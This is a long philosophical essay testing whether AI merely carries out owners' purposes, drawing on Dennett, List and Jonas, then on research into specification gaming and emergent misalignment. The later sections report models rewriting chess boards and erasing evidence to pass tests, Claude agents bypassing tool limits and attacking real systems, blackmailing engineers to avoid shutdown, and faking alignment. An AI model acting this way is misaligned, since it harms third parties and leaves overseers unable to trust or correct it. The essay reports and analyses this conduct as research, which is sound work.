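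Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, questions the biology behind Dennett's reply to philosophers such as John Searle, who hold that a computer's states are about something only because its programmer's thoughts are. Dennett's comparison works only if natural selection explains people's traits the way a programmer's design explains a program's. The philosopher Elliott Sober denied that it does. On his view, if a mutation gives one of two siblings a useful trait, the other dies young, and the first passes the trait to a child, the child has it because of mutation and inheritance, not because the other sibling died. Karen Neander and others answer that selection does help to explain traits when small changes accumulate over many generations, and the question remains open.

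If Sober is right, Dennett can't rely on the comparison with genes, but he can still use the robot example, because the robot's change of mission has nothing to do with evolution. Sober's reasoning may also count against the argument from origin. If selection never explains where the selected individuals' traits came from, then developers who reward a model's successful attempts have not put the successful methods into it. The parallel is loose, though, because training changes the model itself, whereas natural selection only determines which individuals reproduce.

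A comparison with parents avoids the dispute about evolution. The philosopher Christian List argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that parents do much to shape who their child becomes, but the grown child is a separate agent. List thinks the same is true of an AI system above some threshold of autonomy, regardless of who designed or runs it. The comparison doesn't establish where that threshold lies or whether any present system has passed it.

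### The argument from ownership

Marx gives this argument its best support when he describes the working day from the employer's side. He writes that a capitalist who hires a worker for a day has the same right to use what he has paid for as if he had hired a horse. To the capitalist, production is "a process between things that the capitalist has purchased", and the product belongs to him just as the wine fermenting in his cellar does.

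But the same chapter shows that this right does not automatically make what the capitalist has paid for serve his ends. He has to watch that the work is done properly and that nobody wastes material, and Marx says he keeps "a penal code of his own" for the purpose.

Slaveholders had a more complete legal claim to their workers than any employer has. In a footnote to chapter 7, Marx recalls that ancient writers classed the enslaved worker as a speaking tool, the animal as a half-speaking tool and the plow as a mute one. He then describes how enslaved people in the American South rejected this status by damaging their tools and mistreating the animals. Owners responded by supplying only the heaviest and clumsiest implements, which the traveler Frederick Law Olmsted estimated made the work at least ten percent harder. Some of Olmsted's information came from slaveholders, who had reason to blame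 the people they enslaved, so the details deserve caution. But many thousands of enslaved people escaped and others rebelled, which shows that they had goals of their own even if some of those details are wrong.

The comparison with slavery supports only one logical point, that legal ownership does not determine what the owned person or system pursues. It does not suggest that AI systems resemble enslaved people, or that owning software resembles what slaveholders did. Enslaved people were human beings with a right to freedom, and slavery was a crime against them. Nobody has shown that an AI can suffer or that owning one wrongs it.

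Someone could restrict the premise to nonhuman property, but an ox that refuses the plow is property too. Restricting it to property that is not alive avoids all these cases, but ownership then plays no part in the premise. A machine that nobody owned would be just as lifeless, so the argument becomes the argument from lack.

Ownership does make it more likely that a machine serves its owner, because the owner has the right to alter or scrap it and usually wants to when it misbehaves. This is a weak reason to expect obedience, and it gets weaker when owners can't easily tell what a machine is doing. A farmer can see that the ox has stopped, but a company that runs a million copies of a language model reads very little of what they produce.

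### The argument from lack

One argument is that existing machines have no needs, and so no goals of their own. A chess program has no hunger, no fear and no future that the game could spoil, so only its opponent and its programmers seem to have a stake in the result. On this view, people who say the program wants to win are attributing a human purpose to it for convenience. This is the strongest of the three arguments, because it rests on a real difference between existing machines and the engineers, collies and enslaved people who were counterexamples to the other two. But it doesn't depend on the theory of labor, because a computer assembled out of sand by lightning would lack needs in the same way.

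In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett used a chess computer to set out three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, a person traces the currents through the circuits, which would work in principle but take far too long. From the design stance, a person assumes the program works as written and follows its instructions. By then, even the designers of the best chess computers could no longer do this in practice. From the intentional stance, a person asks which move is most rational, given the computer's goals, the rules and the information it has. An opponent needs this stance to have much hope of winning, while a repairman looking for a loose wire uses the physical one.

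Dennett agreed that people attribute the goals. He thought it made no difference whether the goals were called desires or "Intentional whatnots", because the predictions are the same. He also noted that players attribute goals to chess computers regardless of the computers' origin, their material or whether they are conscious. A chess computer plays the same way even if its opponent refuses to talk about what it is trying to do.

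One objection is that people could describe almost anything as having goals. A thermostat "wants" the room to be at 20 degrees. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, offers a test for when such descriptions are useful. One simple mechanism explains everything a thermostat does, so mentioning its goal adds nothing. An animal may get food by digging, climbing, stalking or stealing, and no single mechanism covers these activities. They all lead to food, and anyone who leaves this out will miss the pattern.

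A present-day coding agent, a language model that writes and runs software, probably qualifies by this standard. If its program fails a test, it may rewrite a function, install a missing library or search the documentation. These steps share little except that each makes the program more likely to pass. The agent produces them all by predicting the next token, but the same process also produces poems and tax advice, so an observer can't use that fact alone to predict what the agent will do after the next failure.

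List treats successful prediction only as evidence of agency. On his account, an agent must have internal states that represent how things are, states that represent how they should be, and the ability to act on both. Critics doubt that language models have any such states, since the models may give contradictory answers when the wording of a question changes. Emily Bender and her colleagues called them "stochastic parrots", which produce statistically likely text without understanding it. List replies in *Can AI systems have free will?* that a system under pressure to predict text well may develop something like beliefs as a by-product, because representing the world accurately helps with prediction. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that individual artificial neurons in some models tracked the locations of places and the dates of events. This is evidence for the first kind of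 state only. An accurate representation of the world is compatible with any goal or none, so researchers have to look for goals separately.

### Agents without bodies of their own

List and the philosopher Philip Pettit developed these conditions largely for organizations. They argue that companies, courts and states can be agents distinct from their members. In List's view, a strike or a crowd is not an agent, because the individuals remain the agents even when they act together. One reason to take the claim about organizations literally is that an organization can reach a decision that none of its members supports.

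Suppose a three-person hospital committee has a rule that it will buy a booking system if the system is safe, affordable and lawful. Each member has one doubt:

| | Safe | Affordable | Lawful | Buy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Carla | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

All three would vote against the purchase, but each condition passes two to one. A committee that votes on the conditions and applies its rule must therefore buy the system. If it votes directly on the purchase, it rejects the system and contradicts its own findings. To act consistently, an organization will sometimes have to act on a view that none of its members holds, and List concludes that its attitudes are not simply a tally of theirs.

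A company has no metabolism and feels nothing, so if it can be an agent, an agent does not need a living body of its own. Anyone who accepts the parity argument about capital should readily accept this. The natural reply is that Ana, Ben and Carla have bodies and needs, and the committee has a stake only through them. In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) goes further and asks whether groups really exist, contrasting List and Pettit's view with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's account of how individuals evolved to coordinate their intentions.

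These doubts could defeat the case for corporate agents, but they don't apply well to AI. List points out that people make up a company, whereas they only cause an AI system to exist and influence what it does. If all three committee members changed their minds overnight, the committee's decision could change in the morning, but a coding agent would keep working as before if its builders changed theirs.

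### Does a goal require a living body?

Some philosophers hold that only a thing that keeps itself in existence can have goals. In 1943 Norbert Wiener and two colleagues cited a torpedo that steers toward its target as an example of a machine with a purpose of its own. Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher of biology, objected that such a torpedo serves a purpose but doesn't have one. His reason, like Andryushchenko's in the Soviet debate, was that an organism, unlike a machine, must stay active to exist. For Jonas, this need gives the organism something to be concerned about.

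A more recent version uses Kant's idea of a whole whose parts exist by means of one another and for one another's sake. In a tree, for example, the leaves feed the trunk and the trunk supports the leaves. A watch is not such a whole, because its wheels move one another but do not make or repair one another. *Can AI systems have free will?* cites a 2017 article in which Farnsworth argues that robots lack free will mainly because none of them is a "Kantian whole."

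A coding agent clearly fails this requirement. Technicians replace its chips, its owner pays for the electricity, and its parameters could sit on a disk for ten years without it doing anything. Dennett's giant robot would come closer, because it looks for its own energy and repair materials. Elsewhere Dennett describes human beings as "a sort of robot", meaning self-controlling, self-sustaining mechanisms that natural selection designed. If he is right, the requirement rules out the machines of 2026 but not machines in general. Rejecting a fully self-maintaining robot because engineers had built it would repeat the argument from origin.

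Ilyenkov requires a thinking being to take part in social practice, and Malm requires intentions of the kind that make people answerable. Both also set a higher standard than the pursuit of an outcome. A high standard may be justified. Nothing can go well or badly for a thing with no stake in anything, which matters to the question of whether switching off an AI could wrong it. Jonas may well be right that existing AIs have no goals in this demanding sense, and no experiment on their behavior would prove him wrong.

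### Dangerous without a stake

The torpedo that Jonas said had no purpose could still sink a ship. In 1943 the German navy introduced one that steered toward the noise of propellers. It could also steer toward the submarine that fired it, so crews had orders to dive and keep silent after firing. The weapon belonged to their own side, which had built it, and it had no stake in the war, but it was still a danger to them. The torpedo was barely an agent, because it had only one way of finding a target, and silence was enough to defeat it. A machine with many ways of reaching an outcome would be harder to escape, whether or not it cared about the outcome.

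A geranium is the opposite case. It keeps itself alive, its parts support one another, and it does badly without water. It therefore meets Jonas's and Kant's criteria far better than any computer does, but nobody needs to take precautions against what it might try to do.

If everyone reserved the word "goal" for living things and said that an AI agent has only a "target", the warnings about rogue AI would still apply. The concern would be that an AI may acquire a target that nobody chose, look for new means when someone blocks it, and get beyond the control of the people responsible. A hospital manager whose booking agent kept finding new ways to shorten the waiting list would have the same problem whichever word she used. For much the same reason, *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of Dennett written for people who work on AI safety, recommends giving up the argument over whether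 such systems "are agents".

The change of vocabulary also separates two claims within the instrument view. Jonas's argument supports the claim that an AI has no goals of its own, if "goals" means goals that matter to the thing that has them. It doesn't support the claim that an AI only carries out other people's or capital's purposes, because a machine that cares about nothing can still pursue a target that its owners never chose and would have paid to prevent.

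## Specification gaming as a test of the instrument view, 2016–2026

The instrument view implies that no existing machine pursues a target its owners never chose, which is a claim about behavior. If an AI only carries out its owners' purposes, its behavior should track their interests. It will sometimes go wrong, as looms do, but its errors should look like faults, which aren't aimed at anything. A cancer-scan tool, for example, mislabels some harmless spots as cancer and misses some cancers, but when an engineer corrects one error, the tool doesn't find another way to make it.

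If an AI has a goal of its own, its departures from its owners' interests should favor one outcome, recur in different situations and continue by other means when someone blocks them. They should also leave the owner worse off, since otherwise the owner may have wanted them. Adapting to a block is the strongest sign, because a fault can also favor one outcome. A car with a bent axle always pulls to the left, but it won't take another route if its way is blocked.

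Most of the evidence concerns specification gaming, in which a system scores well on its stated objective in a way that defeats the objective's purpose. Engineers also call it reward hacking.

### How a score comes apart from its purpose

Suppose a clinic wants its patients treated sooner and scores its booking agent by how many names leave the waiting list. The agent can fill appointments that other patients have canceled, which clears 40 names in the first round, 20 in the second, 10 in the third and fewer after that, because the easy matches go first. Or it can record patients who missed a phone call as no longer wanting treatment, which clears 15 names every round, all belonging to patients who still need a doctor. Each round, it picks whichever action clears more names.

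| Round | Action | Names cleared so far (score) | Patients treated minus patients dropped (aim) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fills appointments | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | Fills appointments | 60 | 60 |
| 3 | Drops patients | 75 | 45 |
| 4 | Drops patients | 90 | 30 |
| 5 | Drops patients | 105 | 15 |
| 6 | Drops patients | 120 | 0 |
| 7 | Drops patients | 135 | −15 |

The score and the aim are the same number for the first two rounds, so a clinic that tested the agent only that long would find nothing wrong. By the sixth round the score has doubled again, but the agent has dropped as many patients as it has helped.

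Now the manager forbids the agent to drop anyone from the list. If the agent can only fill appointments, it goes back to doing that and clears 10 names a round. If it can also move patients to another department's list, which clears 12 names a round, it does that instead. Anyone who knew how the agent was scored and which actions were available could have predicted this.

The best-known early case is from 2016, when researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. Players are supposed to finish the race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers used those points as the agent's reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, ran into other boats and never finished the race, but the agent scored about 20 percent more on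 average than human players.

A defender of the instrument view can easily reply that the boat did what the researchers rewarded, and that the mistake was theirs. The agent had learned from points alone, so it had no information that anyone cared about the race.

### Models that can read the instructions

That answer is less convincing for language models, which can understand what the user wants. In 2025 the nonprofit METR looked for gaming in its own tests by monitoring models' chains of thought, the working text a model writes before it acts. METR reported in its *Progress Report* (2025) that the systems cheated even though they were aware that this did not match users' intentions. METR's automated review of GPT-5's reasoning, carried out before OpenAI released the model, also found many cases of cheating.

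A gap between score and purpose can arise without cheating. When METR ran an agent on a small set of real software tasks, the agent's code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed a manual review. A reviewer may reject working code because it will be hard to maintain, which the tests don't measure. An agent trained on tests could neglect maintainability without evading anyone, and the instrument view's description of such failures as faults seems adequate here.

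In a clearer case, Palisade Research, another nonprofit, had language models play to win against Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than they are, on a computer where they could also edit the file that recorded the position. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 percent of games and DeepSeek's R1 in 8 percent. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a skeptical review from the UK AI Security Institute by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, reports both figures. It objects that Palisade also counted merely unexpected moves as hacks, when a strange move may just be a bad one, but it accepts the claim about o3. The models were especially likely to cheat after being told that they could not win by normal play.

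Rewriting the board is always directed at winning, and it is a response to an obstacle. It also works against the user, because someone who wanted to know how well o3 plays learns nothing from the result. But the model chose only the method, since the user had given it the goal of winning.

In 2026 METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes two of its cases. An OpenAI model ignored instructions to use particular software, then added code to erase the evidence of how it had reached its answer. An Anthropic agent exploited loopholes in its assignment although the programmer had told it not to cheat or use workarounds. This agent's behavior can't be excused, as the boat's was, by a failure to tell it what was not wanted.

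A system that pursues only its score has a reason to erase the evidence of a shortcut whenever the grader would mark the shortcut down. Erasing it looks more sinister but need not hide a longer plan. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) goes further, concluding that agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge. Futurism reports that METR's researchers nonetheless saw no cause for alarm yet.

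### Claude on other people's websites

Gaming a test mainly harms the people who set it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes Claude models acting on real websites in ways nobody had intended. Some exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or submitted sensitive forms. Others accessed data that required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to get around the limits of their own page-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

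Most of these cases were forms of what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. This is very close to agency in the minimal sense, but it does not yet amount to having a goal of its own, because such a goal has to last from one situation to another and not just through a single task.

The case that made the news is among the weaker evidence against the instrument view. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18 Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out, as it had been told to do. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders, and the model submitted a form saying that it might have information about a killing. The site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the police,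 who learned of it from Anthropic in October. They replied that such cases involve real victims and grieving families. The model behaved badly, but it bypassed no restriction and more or less did the job it was given, so its carelessness in following a careless instruction fits the instrument view well. The link shorteners are less dramatic but stronger evidence against that view, because Claude went around a limit that was in place.

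None of this shows how common such behavior is. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic gave neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs that contained one. The company switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring worked.

In one test, the UK AI Security Institute had Claude Mythos 5 try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards against hacking off. In nine of 43 runs, or about 21 percent, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

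### Do the errors have a direction?

The closest thing to a test of the two predictions against each other is a long analysis of similar incidents that Anthropic published a month before the October report. In four security exercises, Claude models had broken into real systems. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment had left it open. Anthropic first gave essentially the instrument view's explanation, that the models had attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of the simulation. After a closer look, it decided that the mistake was not innocent, because the models had tended to read the evidence in whatever way let them carry on.

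Suppose a model misreads ten clues about whether its surroundings are real, and each error is equally likely to favor continuing or stopping. The chance that all ten favor continuing is

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024.

The reported incidents are a skewed sample, so a run of errors in one direction is not good evidence of a bias. A model that wrongly took a simulation for the real world would have stopped, and nobody would have written a report about it.

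To get around this problem, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs one at a time, without the task that led to them. Those copies were much more likely to recognize a real system, so the model read the same evidence differently when it had an exercise to finish. The researchers also restarted the incident from various points after editing the record to make it clearer that the environment was real. Mythos 5 then acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. An older model, Opus 4.7, had recognized that its target was a real company and assumed it was allowed to attack. It went ahead far less often when there were clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

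Undirected faults would not produce this pattern. But equally important, Anthropic found no evidence that the models pursued any goal beyond the exercise they had been given. Some tried to abandon the exercise, and one stopped its attack as soon as it realized that its environment was real. The models did not try to hide what they had done.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* concludes that such a system is "behaving exactly as instructed, on a false premise it defended against contrary evidence." A Marxist could almost adopt this conclusion, but would still need to explain why the model defended the premise when nobody had instructed it to.

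### Why companies put up with it

Marxists can explain much of this history by competition between firms. Suppose a company trains a model on ten million attempts at software tasks. If an engineer spent fifteen minutes judging each attempt, the work would take 2.5 million hours, or 1,250 working years, and cost $125 million at $50 an hour. A program that runs some tests costs almost nothing. A company that insisted on careful human judgment would fall behind one that didn't, so they all train on the cheap score. The gap between the score and the purpose of the task exists partly because closing it takes living labor, which firms try to economize on.

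Companies also knew about the problem when they released systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 lists reward hacking among the risks the company had tested for, and OpenAI released GPT-5 although METR had caught it cheating. By September 2026 both companies were slowing some releases and pausing some training, but "neither is stopping," according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). A laboratory that stopped would lose its customers to a rival, much like the mill owner who spent his money on good dinners.

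This explains why the flaw is tolerated and perhaps why it exists, but not what form the behavior takes. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. (The newer models acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the real difference may be larger or smaller.) All three models have the same owner, and the pressure to make money had hardly eased in the meantime. Anthropic tentatively attributes the drop to a change in its training tasks. Nobody could have predicted it from the company's finances alone.

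Gaming does not depend on private profit either. The Soviet magazine *Krokodil* once printed a cartoon of a factory that had met its quota, set by weight, with a single gigantic nail. If a workers' cooperative trained a booking agent to shorten the waiting list, the agent would also drop patients, although the cooperative might change the score sooner because it would have no investors to answer to.

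### Washoe, Nim and the skeptics

Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and thrilled her trainers by signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, whose longest sentence had sixteen signs and mostly repeated a request for an orange. Terrace found that the humans had been prompting the signs without realizing it.

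The review criticizes the AI research for relying on anecdotes, lacking control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describing models in the language of human intentions. In the best-known anecdote, GPT-4 tricked a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle meant to keep machines out, but a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had done the browsing. In other experiments, researchers instructed a model to achieve a goal at all costs and also to shut itself down, then reported its wavering as resistance. Summerfield and colleagues suggest repeating such a study with instructions to recommend one dessert and information that another is better. The model may waver in the same way, and nobody would call that a threat to humanity. Summerfield and colleagues add that a model can play many roles, just as an actor can play a gangster without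 being one.

These are good criticisms, and they weaken METR's claim that models were "aware" of cheating, which takes the models' written reasoning at face value. Other experiments have found that this reasoning often omits a hint that changed the model's answer. METR replies, in effect, that this depends on how hard the hint is to use. When a model had to reason in writing to use a hint, the text almost always contained enough for a monitor to detect the hint's use.

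Anthropic has since conceded that the skeptics' point applies to its own work, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. But the error ran in the opposite direction from the one the skeptics expected, because taking the model's words literally had made its conduct look like an honest mistake. Researchers corrected the error with experiments in which they changed one part of the record and observed what the model did next, which is the kind of controlled comparison the review calls for.

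The skeptics also support the instrument view less than they may seem to. They regard specification gaming as well documented, and note that coding agents already set themselves intermediate goals that no one specified, such as downloading a software library. They say Nim signed more or less at random until he got what he wanted, and compare this to reward hacking. On this explanation, Nim did not have language, but he still wanted an orange and had learned how to get one.

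### Pursuing a score and having a lasting goal

There is now strong evidence that models pursue success on a task by means their makers or users have ruled out. It comes from chess, software and real websites, and it doesn't depend on knowing what happens inside the models. When models depart from their instructions, they tend to do so in ways that help complete the task, and they often switch methods when something blocks them. The prediction that these departures would look like undirected faults has therefore failed. Models have also breached outside organizations' systems, and the models' owners have had training interrupted as a result.

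People set every one of these tasks and chose every score, as a supporter of the instrument view can point out, but they chose the score as a measurement. No one at the clinic wanted a short list of untreated patients. That outcome meets half of the definition of a machine's own goal, because neither the machine's makers nor its owners chose it.

The other half is persistence across situations, and the evidence for it is much thinner. Models repeatedly tend to finish the current task regardless of limits, but this habit doesn't show that they are working toward anything beyond the task. To show a lasting goal, researchers would need to find a model carrying something from one task to the next, for example by using its work on a booking system to secure access that would raise its score on a later job. The investigation of September 2026 looked for goals beyond the assigned task and found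 none. However, after a experiment in which training on gaming had led to wider misconduct, Anthropic researchers wrote in November 2025 that models which learn to reward hack "may develop reward-related goals and pursue them in other situations", as quoted by CyberScoop.

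## Emergent misalignment as a test of the instrument view, 2025–2026

In 2025 researchers found that training a language model in one narrow kind of bad behavior could make it behave badly on subjects the training didn't cover, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The instrument view gives no reason to expect this. It would lead a company that trains a model on bad code to expect bad code, but not praise for Nazis, which the company has no use for.

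### Six thousand examples of insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, found the effect by accident, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). They were studying whether models can describe their own tendencies. They had fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a small set of examples) to prefer an even chance of $100 to a certain $50. The model then described its approach as "bold", although the examples never mentioned risk.

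Next they fine-tuned GPT-4o, the model behind most versions of ChatGPT at the time, on 6,000 examples. Each example paired a request for code with a program that had a security flaw, without pointing out the flaw. The tuned model rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100 and its own alignment at 40, so the researchers began asking it about other things. It refused to give a recipe for napalm, but it answered some harmless questions alarmingly. When they asked for three philosophical thoughts, it wrote that AI should enslave humans. It advised a user who was fed up with her husband to poison him.

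On a small selection of questions, 20 percent of the tuned model's answers were misaligned. On a larger set the figure was 5.9 percent, while the original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. Scimex's *AIs behaving badly*, a press summary of the version *Nature* published in January 2026, adds that the tuned model wrote insecure code 80 percent of the time, so the narrow behavior was much more consistent than the broad misalignment. Training on numbers with negative associations, such as 666 and 1488, had a similar effect.

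As a control, Betley's team kept the insecure programs but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. Models trained on these examples gave almost no misaligned answers to the same questions. If bad code damaged a model the way grit damages a gearbox, these models should have become misaligned too.

A possible explanation is that training treats each example as evidence about the kind of author who would write it. Suppose one author in a hundred is malicious. Malicious authors leave a security flaw in 90 percent of their programs and honest ones in 5 percent. The odds of malice start at 1 to 99, and each flawed program multiplies them by

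0.90 / 0.05 = 18.

After two flawed programs, the odds that the author is malicious are 324 to 99, or about 77 percent. If a teacher has asked for the flaw, both kinds of author supply it equally often, so the odds don't change. Training doesn't perform this calculation explicitly, but it may have a similar result. A malicious author would presumably give malicious advice about husbands too.

The control is less clear-cut than it first looked. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) retested models trained on the classroom version, placing each question within a request to prepare teaching materials. GPT-4.1 then gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time, though GPT-4o did so only 0.3 percent of the time. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) found that a smaller model gave at least as many misaligned answers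 after training on the classroom version as after training on the original. Yet the first training step pushed that model slightly harder toward misaligned answers when the code came without the classroom framing. The implied intention seems to make a difference, but the difference does not always show in a model's answers.

### A direction inside the model

In June 2025, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a mechanism in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They produced the same effect by training models on wrong advice about health, law and other subjects. A model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. The researchers then looked for what had changed inside GPT-4o.

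As a model reads and writes, it represents each token by a long list of numbers, *h*. A second network can break such lists down into features, each of which is a direction *v* that the numbers can move in. Wang and colleagues picked out 1,000 of 2.1 million features, based on how much more active they became after the bad training. They tested each by adding some multiple of it to the model's internal numbers:

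*h*′ = *h* + α*v*.

Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. Setting α positive for the strongest one made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and setting it negative suppressed such answers in the tuned models.

In ordinary text, that feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm. They propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters when it first learns to predict text, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with their other traits, because this makes the training examples more probable. References to a "bad boy" persona also appeared in the written reasoning of some of the reasoning models they trained.

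This finding bears on the fetishism charge because Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona by examining the model itself, whereas examining a coat doesn't reveal its value. They could also turn the behavior up or down without changing who owned the model.

The effect was also easy to reverse, at least on the usual questions. Further training on 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1 percent, and the same number of examples of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5 percent. But Dubiński and colleagues showed that such repairs can leave misalignment that those questions miss. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes and contained poison. It gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. In another test, they followed the insecure code with 10,000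 examples of good behavior. Misaligned answers almost vanished, but were about ten times as common (though still only 0.41 percent) when the prompt resembled the original coding tasks.

One rival explanation, given in the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), is that narrow training erodes earlier safety training. This can't fully explain the effect, because Wang and colleagues produced about as much misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that a model may also get worse at keeping its characters distinct.

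Nadaf's experiments support the persona account more directly. Nadaf had a model read the same text twice, once after an instruction that the speaker was dangerously reckless and once after one that the speaker was carefully cautious. The difference in the model's internal numbers gave a small set of directions that existed before any bad training. Blocking these directions during the training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, and adding them to the untouched model raised the rate to as much as 45.4 percent. But Nadaf used only one model, and the blocking also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior.

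### Permission to cheat

Betley's team deliberately gave their model bad examples. Anthropic asked whether the same misalignment could arise in the reinforcement learning that companies use to build their products, where models sometimes discover bad behavior for themselves. In a study it released on November 21, 2025, researchers gave a model hints about how to game its tests and then trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. CyberScoop's *New research finds that Claude breaks bad* reports that it also sabotaged safety research, framed colleagues in test scenarios and pretended to be aligned.

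In one scenario, hackers offered to free the model from its restrictions if it gave them secret access to a system. The model turned them down, but in its written reasoning it treated the offer as a possible opportunity and concluded that the risk of getting caught was too high. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, Anthropic's usual training on human ratings only partly fixed the model, which then behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in programming work.

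Telling the model during training that gaming the tests was allowed did help. It still gamed them, but its wider misconduct fell dramatically, whereas strict warnings against gaming made the misconduct worse. This fits the explanation of the classroom control. A model that cheats after a warning is acting like someone who breaks rules, and such people do other bad things as well. Permission avoids this because the model is then following instructions. A factory that posts safety rules but pays bonuses for ignoring them may similarly teach its workers to disregard other rules.

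The result is awkward for the instrument view because the strict warnings were the clearest statement of what the model's makers wanted. Warning the model against a behavior while rewarding that behavior moved the model further from its makers' purposes than dropping the objection did.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment with an open model, Llama 3.3, and 103 programming problems with faulty tests that an honest solution would fail. Models that learned to cheat without permission became more misaligned, while those given permission to cheat scored about the same as models that never cheated. Jose and Stastny mention another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit from permission, so the remedy may depend on the model or the setup. Dubiński and colleagues found in their fine-tuning experiments that permission often left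 a trigger, so that a prompt resembling the original permission could bring the misconduct back, sometimes even if it meant the opposite.

Jose and Stastny also tried to change the model's attitude before it learned to cheat. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents explaining that gaming a test helps developers find its weaknesses. The model then spoke well of gaming and defended this opinion when challenged, but its stated opinion did not predict how learning to cheat would affect it. It became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

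In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, the follow-up closest to commercial practice, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model at Anthropic on 80 of the company's own training environments that they knew could be gamed. They consider this a plausible stand-in for an ordinary training run in which nobody had worked hard to prevent cheating. In simulated security exercises, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key, even after it had described those systems as real. The version from before this training never made an unauthorized attack.

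### Two readings

One reading of these results is that a misaligned model replays characters from human writing. Ding Xiao, a computer scientist at the Harbin Institute of Technology, wrote in the *People's Daily* in July 2026 that AI's bad behavior is more like a "reappearance" of patterns already present in human information. This reading fits the Marxist account of AI as objectified social content well, because people wrote the villains, companies collected the text, and the model reproduces what the text contained.

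There is good evidence that emergent misalignment draws on stories in the training data. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the likely sources of the features that control it, and found recurring stories of villains and domination. The search shows which texts match the features, but not whether training on those texts is enough to make a model misbehave.

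Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about an earlier problem, in which Claude models blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think the models had too little safety training for such situations and fell back on expectations about AI most likely learned from science fiction. In one test, the models misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

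On the other reading, the model has acquired a disposition that no owner wanted, and it carries that disposition into new situations. The evidence is that the model recommended poison, which Betley's team had neither asked for nor expected.

These readings mostly answer different questions. The first is about where the behavior came from, and the second is about what the system now tends to do. A young man in a feuding family may learn whom to hate entirely from his grandparents' stories. His neighbors still need to know that he has this hatred and has bought a gun, even though the hatred is social in origin.

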